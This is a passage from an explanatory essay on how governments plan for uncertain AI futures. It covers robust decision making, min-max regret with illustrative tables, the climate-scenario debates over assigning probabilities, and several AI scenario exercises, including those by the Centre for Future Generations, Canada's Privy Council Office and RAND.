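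*AI 2027* has had some influence. Lifland told Filan that it had led people to start working on AI safety, and the AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Any effect on the speed of AI development is much harder to establish, because companies already had strong commercial reasons to automate coding and governments were also responding to real incidents.

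The group has since moved further toward trying to influence events. Its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), is at least partly prescriptive, according to Lifland, because it shows the US government acting as the group hopes it will. Grading it for accuracy would therefore miss its purpose. The group's numerical forecasts now assume that only technical limits hold AI back, so nobody will be able to score them if governments slow it down.

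## Scenario exercises in government and the case for planning without probabilities

A government often has to decide what to do about AI before forecasters agree on what is coming. Some planners argue that it should then leave probabilities out, at least at first, and look for policies that would work tolerably well in many futures.

Advocates of planning without probabilities have *deep uncertainty* in mind. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), a study of climate policy, uses this term when the people with a stake in a decision don't know, or don't agree on, how the system works and what numbers to put into a model of it. AI timelines fit the description, since forecasters disagree about both the doubling time in METR's data and the kind of curve to fit to it.

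Most governments instead rank risks by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top of the list. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, cite Britain as a warning. Influenza topped its national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for asymptomatic spread, which occurred with COVID-19. The assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or that officials give a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000. If one adviser puts the yearly chance of some AI disaster at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, whether the government prepares for it depends on which adviser it believes.

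In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity rest on personal judgment, which they consider too weak a basis for policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but someone estimating the chance of extinction from AI has neither past cases nor an accepted theory to work from.

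A good forecasting record doesn't help much here, because errors about rare events barely change a forecaster's score. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%. She has exaggerated the risk a hundredfold, but her expected score on Brier's scale worsens by only 2 × (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0002. Saying 60% on a single question where the true chance is 50% would worsen it by about a hundred times as much.

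The case for planning without probabilities is strong for extinction risk, where a change in the question's wording moved the median answer from 5% to 1 in 15 million. It is much weaker for what AI will be able to do next year, because forecasters can score those predictions and learn from the results.

### Robust decision making

The best-developed way to plan without agreed probabilities is *robust decision making*, which began at RAND in the early 1990s. Two of its originators, Lempert and Popper, say they had been working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes was studying how imperfect computer models could inform decisions. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) asked which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future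 will bring.

In this method, planners propose a policy, and a computer runs it through a model of the problem many times, each time with a different combination of assumptions. The planners look for the combinations in which the policy does badly and work out what these have in common. They then change the policy to cope with those conditions and repeat the process until they can accept the failures that remain.

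The runs look like the Monte Carlo simulations in a timelines model, but the planners don't count them to get a probability. The computer samples assumptions to cover the range of possibilities, regardless of how likely each one is, so a policy that fails in 3,000 of 10,000 runs doesn't necessarily have a 30% chance of failing.

Suppose a government proposes to inspect advanced AI models before their release. The runs might show that inspection fails mainly when AI capabilities double in less than four months and hiring a specialist takes more than a year. The planners would have found this scenario by testing the policy instead of writing it beforehand. It also suggests that the government could improve the policy by hiring specialists early.

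Planners can compare policies by their *regret*. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) defines this as the gap between the result of the chosen policy and the best result available to someone who knew the true model. The next table illustrates this with invented costs in billions of pounds and shows the regret in brackets.

| Policy | AI stalls | Steady progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
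|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for harm before acting | 0 (0) | 20 (5) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| License every large model now | 30 (30) | 25 (10) | 30 (0) | 30 |
| Inspect models before release | 6 (6) | 15 (0) | 50 (20) | 20 |

If progress is steady, inspection is the cheapest policy at 15, so a government that waits and pays 20 has a regret of 5. Inspection's largest regret across the scenarios is smaller than that of any other policy, so a government using the *min-max regret* rule would choose it. A government that only wanted to limit the worst possible cost would choose licensing, which never costs more than 30, but it would pay that 30 even if AI stalled. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes this second rule, *max-min*, as often too conservative.

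Inspection does worst when progress is rapid, so the planners add licensing rules, written in advance, that take effect only if models pass an agreed level of capability. Suppose the revised plan costs 10 if AI stalls, 18 with steady progress and 38 with rapid progress. Its largest regret is then 10, half that of inspection alone. Lempert and his colleagues favour policies that adjust in this way. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) give the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive.

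Planners can still use probabilities at the end, in a less demanding form. If the other two futures are equally likely, the cheapest policy on average depends on the chance of rapid progress as follows:

| Chance of rapid progress | Cheapest policy on average |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | Wait |
| 1% to 23% | Inspect |
| 23% to 63% | Inspect, with licensing rules in reserve |
| Above 63% | License now |

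Someone who puts the probability of rapid progress at 25% and someone who puts it at 60% can support the same policy without resolving their disagreement. But the sceptics and concerned participants who debated AI risk for two months still disagreed so much at the end that there may be no policy that suits both groups.

### How the choice of futures brings the weights back

Critics reply that a planner who chooses which futures to plan for has already given them weights. If the planners leave rapid progress out of the regret table, the largest regret from waiting falls from 70 to 5, just below the 6 for inspection, so the government waits. Leaving it out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. If the planners include it, its regret counts in full whether its chance is 50% or one in a million, because the min-max rule uses only the size of the regret.

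Rules that count scenarios have a similar problem. The US government derived a list of emergency capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios, and Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism. A capability that helped only against terrorism would have been useful in 80% of the scenarios, and one that helped in every other kind of emergency in only 20%. Counting scenarios would therefore favor the first capability without anyone having to claim that 80% of future emergencies would be terrorist attacks.

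Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid this in their own plan for AI crises. They chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind, they picked three yes/no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios that covered the eight combinations. Then they rated how much different government capabilities would help in each scenario.

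They accept that this makes the bias visible without removing it. With no explicit weights, they write, "library composition becomes the implicit weighting", and adding weights would bring back the prediction problem they wanted to escape. Their library leans towards disaster because they took the more severe scenario whenever several fitted a combination. Seven of the 28 scenarios are existential, so counting every scenario equally gives existential crises a quarter of the total weight, although they do not claim that a quarter of AI crises will threaten humanity's survival.

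The pilot's results on priorities were more encouraging. Mengesha and colleagues ranked capabilities by several rules, such as counting only those with no substitute or only those that do little harm to third parties. Coordination among government institutions and joint action with other countries came near the top under almost every rule. If this held up, a government could start developing both before deciding how much risk to accept.

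The one exception was the rule that counted only capabilities that would decisively stop a crisis. Under that rule, getting institutions to act together qualified in just 4% of scenarios, and containing AI systems already in use ranked first with 32%. The rankings are also preliminary, since the team rated 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The rules share many of the same ratings, which explains some of the agreement between them.

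### Climate scenarios without probabilities

Climate researchers have argued about whether to give scenarios probabilities for longer than AI forecasters have. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It grouped them into four families, each with a storyline about population, economic growth and technology. It gave no scenario a probability and called them all equally valid.

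The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that policymakers could not judge the danger without knowing how likely the high-emission scenarios were. He warned that if the experts who had built the scenarios refused to estimate their probabilities, less knowledgeable people would guess them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied the same year that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, whereas future emissions depend on social and political choices that nobody can observe in advance.

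Schneider was right about what users would do. The calculation described earlier that divided the variance in temperature projections weighted six scenarios equally, which treats them as equally likely even if nobody intended that. But Grübler and Nakicenovic had identified a real difficulty for forecasters. A forecast of low emissions may depend on policies that the forecast makes look unnecessary. Forecasters can partly avoid this by making the forecast conditional on policy, as the AI Futures Project now does when it gives dates that assume no government slows AI down.

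In 2008, Granger Morgan and David Keith criticized the storylines themselves. Past energy projections had been overconfident, and they thought detailed stories would make this worse. A detailed story makes a future seem more likely than it is, as the experiments on conjunctions found, and also makes it harder to think of other ways the same outcome could happen. A planner who has read about high emissions in a divided, slow-growing world may not consider how a rich, peaceful world could produce them too.

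The most damaging episode involved RCP8.5, a later scenario and the highest of four standard pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011. It came without a probability, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", as if it were the future to expect without new climate policies. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that this was misleading, because the pathway required about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year, arguing that it had closely matched total carbon dioxide emissions up to then and was still useful for planning to mid-century.

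Both sides could be right, because a pathway can fit 15 years of data and still be a poor guide to the next 80, just as very different curves fit METR's measurements. The label "business as usual" did the harm, because it led readers to expect this pathway when the modellers had never estimated how likely it was.

Economists have since applied robust methods to disputes in climate policy. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes work by Iverson (2012), who used the min-max regret rule when people disagreed about how strongly the climate responds to emissions, how much damage warming does, and how to weigh the environment against growth. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* looks for policies that hold up across several models of the climate and economy, without deciding how likely each model is to be right. As its title says,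 this approach favours cutting emissions faster. It does not give a minister an estimate of how much warming to expect.

### Why officials anchor on scenarios anyway

Security planners have also used scenarios. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a paper for the US think tank Brookings, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) contrast "probabilistic" thinking with "possibilistic" thinking, which focuses on how bad an outcome would be rather than how likely it is.

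Before 11 September 2001, US agencies failed to act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons because they thought the plot highly unlikely. People tend to round such small probabilities down to zero. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise, assumed a smallpox attack and found that hospitals had no spare capacity and that state and federal authorities would clash. Both weaknesses would matter in other epidemics, so the exercise was useful even if a smallpox attack was very unlikely.

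But Montgomery and Nelson argue that leaving out probabilities does not stop officials from treating some scenarios as more likely than others. Frightening scenarios are especially hard to judge accurately, because people who are afraid tend to confuse what could happen with what probably will. Agencies can make this worse by commissioning scenarios about only one threat, because their staff will read about that threat and come to think it more likely.

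Planning for an extreme case can also make other disasters more likely. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, which was never very probable. Planning for that case encouraged governments to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which raised the risk of accidental war. A government that mostly rehearses for a rival's sudden breakthrough in AI could make a similar mistake by rushing its own systems into use.

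Their remedy is to commission a varied set of scenarios, including dull ones, and to change as little about the world as possible in each. They warn against "heroic assumptions" about technology, such as an imminent "singularity". This advice is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about which assumptions are heroic. A planner in 2022 who ruled out whatever superforecasters thought very unlikely would have missed AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

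### How AI exercises chose their futures

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published one of the most fully documented sets of AI scenarios. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five, from a plateau in which developers run short of good training data to a rapid takeoff in which AI improves itself. Each scenario begins with its assumptions. The plateau scenario, for example, assumes that AI agents keep losing track of long tasks and that investors lose interest in ever-larger projects. In one of its two endings, cheap local AI spreads widely, and in the other, criminals use openly available models for a wave of cyberattacks.

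The Centre for Future Generations explains how it built its scenarios. Its staff listed 25 factors, kept nine, and turned each into a yes/no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The staff discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. For example, they judged that the United States and China would not start an AI arms race unless AI could automate AI research, which alone rules out 128 combinations, a quarter of the total.

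The staff left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. They did so because they considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because they thought these futures unlikely. A reader who takes the five scenarios as a representative sample of possible futures will therefore overestimate the danger from powerful downloadable models.

The Centre also consulted 20 outside experts with no direct industry affiliations. Their comments changed at least one story. The staff had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but after hearing the case for a long standoff, they wrote an ending for each. The experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, so similarities between these scenarios and *AI 2027* don't independently confirm either.

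The staff decided against giving likelihoods because they wanted policymakers to take each future seriously. But their appendix includes a probability-first forecast from Metaculus, where the median forecast for the best score on RE-Bench, the set of research engineering problems, was 1.21 for the end of 2025. The Centre used the same figure for its takeoff scenario, so on this measure the median forecast matched the fastest of the five futures. Someone who had read only the stories might have assumed that it lay between the plateau and the takeoff.

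Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, helped run a shorter exercise in March 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the one-day workshop, which about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry attended. The organisers chose five scenarios from the 30 combinations of five speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers.

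The organisers favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030. Two of those three assume that people can control it, which the organisers considered highly unlikely but included because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. The workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including human-level AI or superintelligence within five years, but the organisers had built much of that finding into their choice of scenarios.

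Cass-Beggs and da Mota give only verbal likelihoods, such as "unlikely" for a stall, but they also write that even if the chance of such AI within five years were only 5%, ignoring it would be irresponsible. That is a reasonable argument for making plans, which is a small burden, but a weaker one for their proposal to prevent anyone from developing such systems until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. A ban would be a much larger burden, so it matters more whether the chance is 5% or 50%, and how much of the danger the ban would remove.

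RAND's Day After AGI games gave participants a crisis to respond to. Sarma and colleagues report that in games held in 2024, the policies players recommended varied widely with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. This is evidence that assumptions affect advice, at least during a game, but not that playing improved the advice.

| Exercise | How it chose its futures | Likelihoods | Effect on decisions |
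|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Nine yes/no questions, filtered by staff and reviewed by experts | None, by choice | None reported |
| Canadian workshop | Five of 30 combinations, favouring neglected risks | Verbal only | None reported |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Three yes/no features for each kind of crisis | None, by choice | None reported |
| RAND's games | A crisis set by the organisers | Not the purpose | Players' advice varied with their assumptions |

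The reports on these exercises don't compare participants' later decisions with those of similar officials who did not take part. The study of transport planners, who became keener on flexible investments after a day of scenarios, comes closer to measuring an effect, but it had no control group either. A ministry could cheaply run a better test by asking officials to allocate a budget before and after an exercise, and asking a second group to do the same before and after a day of ordinary briefings.

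### Triggers for changing course

In a 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues take a middle position. They advise governments to treat AI forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" instead of planning around a single date. They recommend preparing for AGI the way defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, without first agreeing on its probability.

The review then sorts policies by how much they depend on timing. Governments should build technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems regardless of when they expect advances. Security measures should be based on what AI systems can do, even before companies release them, and be planned for the shorter of the plausible timelines. Help for workers can wait until there are signs of job losses, but governments need to prepare the programmes in advance because setting them up takes years.

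In their review, Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against planning for early AGI. A government that prepares too late may face dangerous systems with no safeguards, whereas one that prepares too early still has useful laboratories and staff. But early rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. People can also justify almost any level of spending by describing a vivid enough catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues resolve this by looking for actions that are useful in many futures, as robust decision making does.

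This advice still relies on judgments of likelihood, because someone has to decide which timelines are "plausible". A person who thinks AGI by 2028 is absurd will draw up different security plans from someone who thinks it quite possible. The review also largely assumes that AI investment and progress will continue, and it does not explore long stagnation in detail. It acknowledges that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations it recommends would not be ready in time.

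Sarma and colleagues propose triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing software projects lasting several weeks by itself or substantially automating more than half of AI research. But later in the review, they warn against treating such indicators as tripwires for automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and surpassed tests meant to last for years, and none of these milestones on its own changed policy dramatically. People also tend to dispute what a milestone means once AI has reached it.

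The triggers would be more useful as scored short-range questions, the kind that Scoblic and Tetlock propose for tracking which scenario is emerging. They need more precise wording first, because "several weeks" of software work fails the clairvoyance test, just as "week-long tasks" did. A usable version would specify the capability test, the success rate, the date and the judge.

An invented example shows what a government could gain from such a question. Suppose that planners have two scenarios, fast and slow progress, and agree that AI has an 80% chance of passing the test by the end of next year if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Forecasters who have never read the scenarios put the overall chance at 31%. If w is the weight on fast progress, then

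0.8w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.31

which gives w = 0.3. If the forecasters later move to 45%, the weight rises to 0.5. The planners get a likelihood for each scenario from people who have not spent days imagining it, and they get it before the test's deadline. The government could also agree in advance to review its plans when w passes some level, without committing itself to a particular response.

The weak point is the link between the test and the scenarios. If another planner thinks that even fast progress gives AI only a 50% chance of passing the test in time, the same 31% forecast implies a weight of 0.53 instead of 0.3. The test result won't settle that dispute, because it doesn't reveal which scenario the world is in. It will show how good the forecasters were, and after several such questions the planners will know how much to rely on them.
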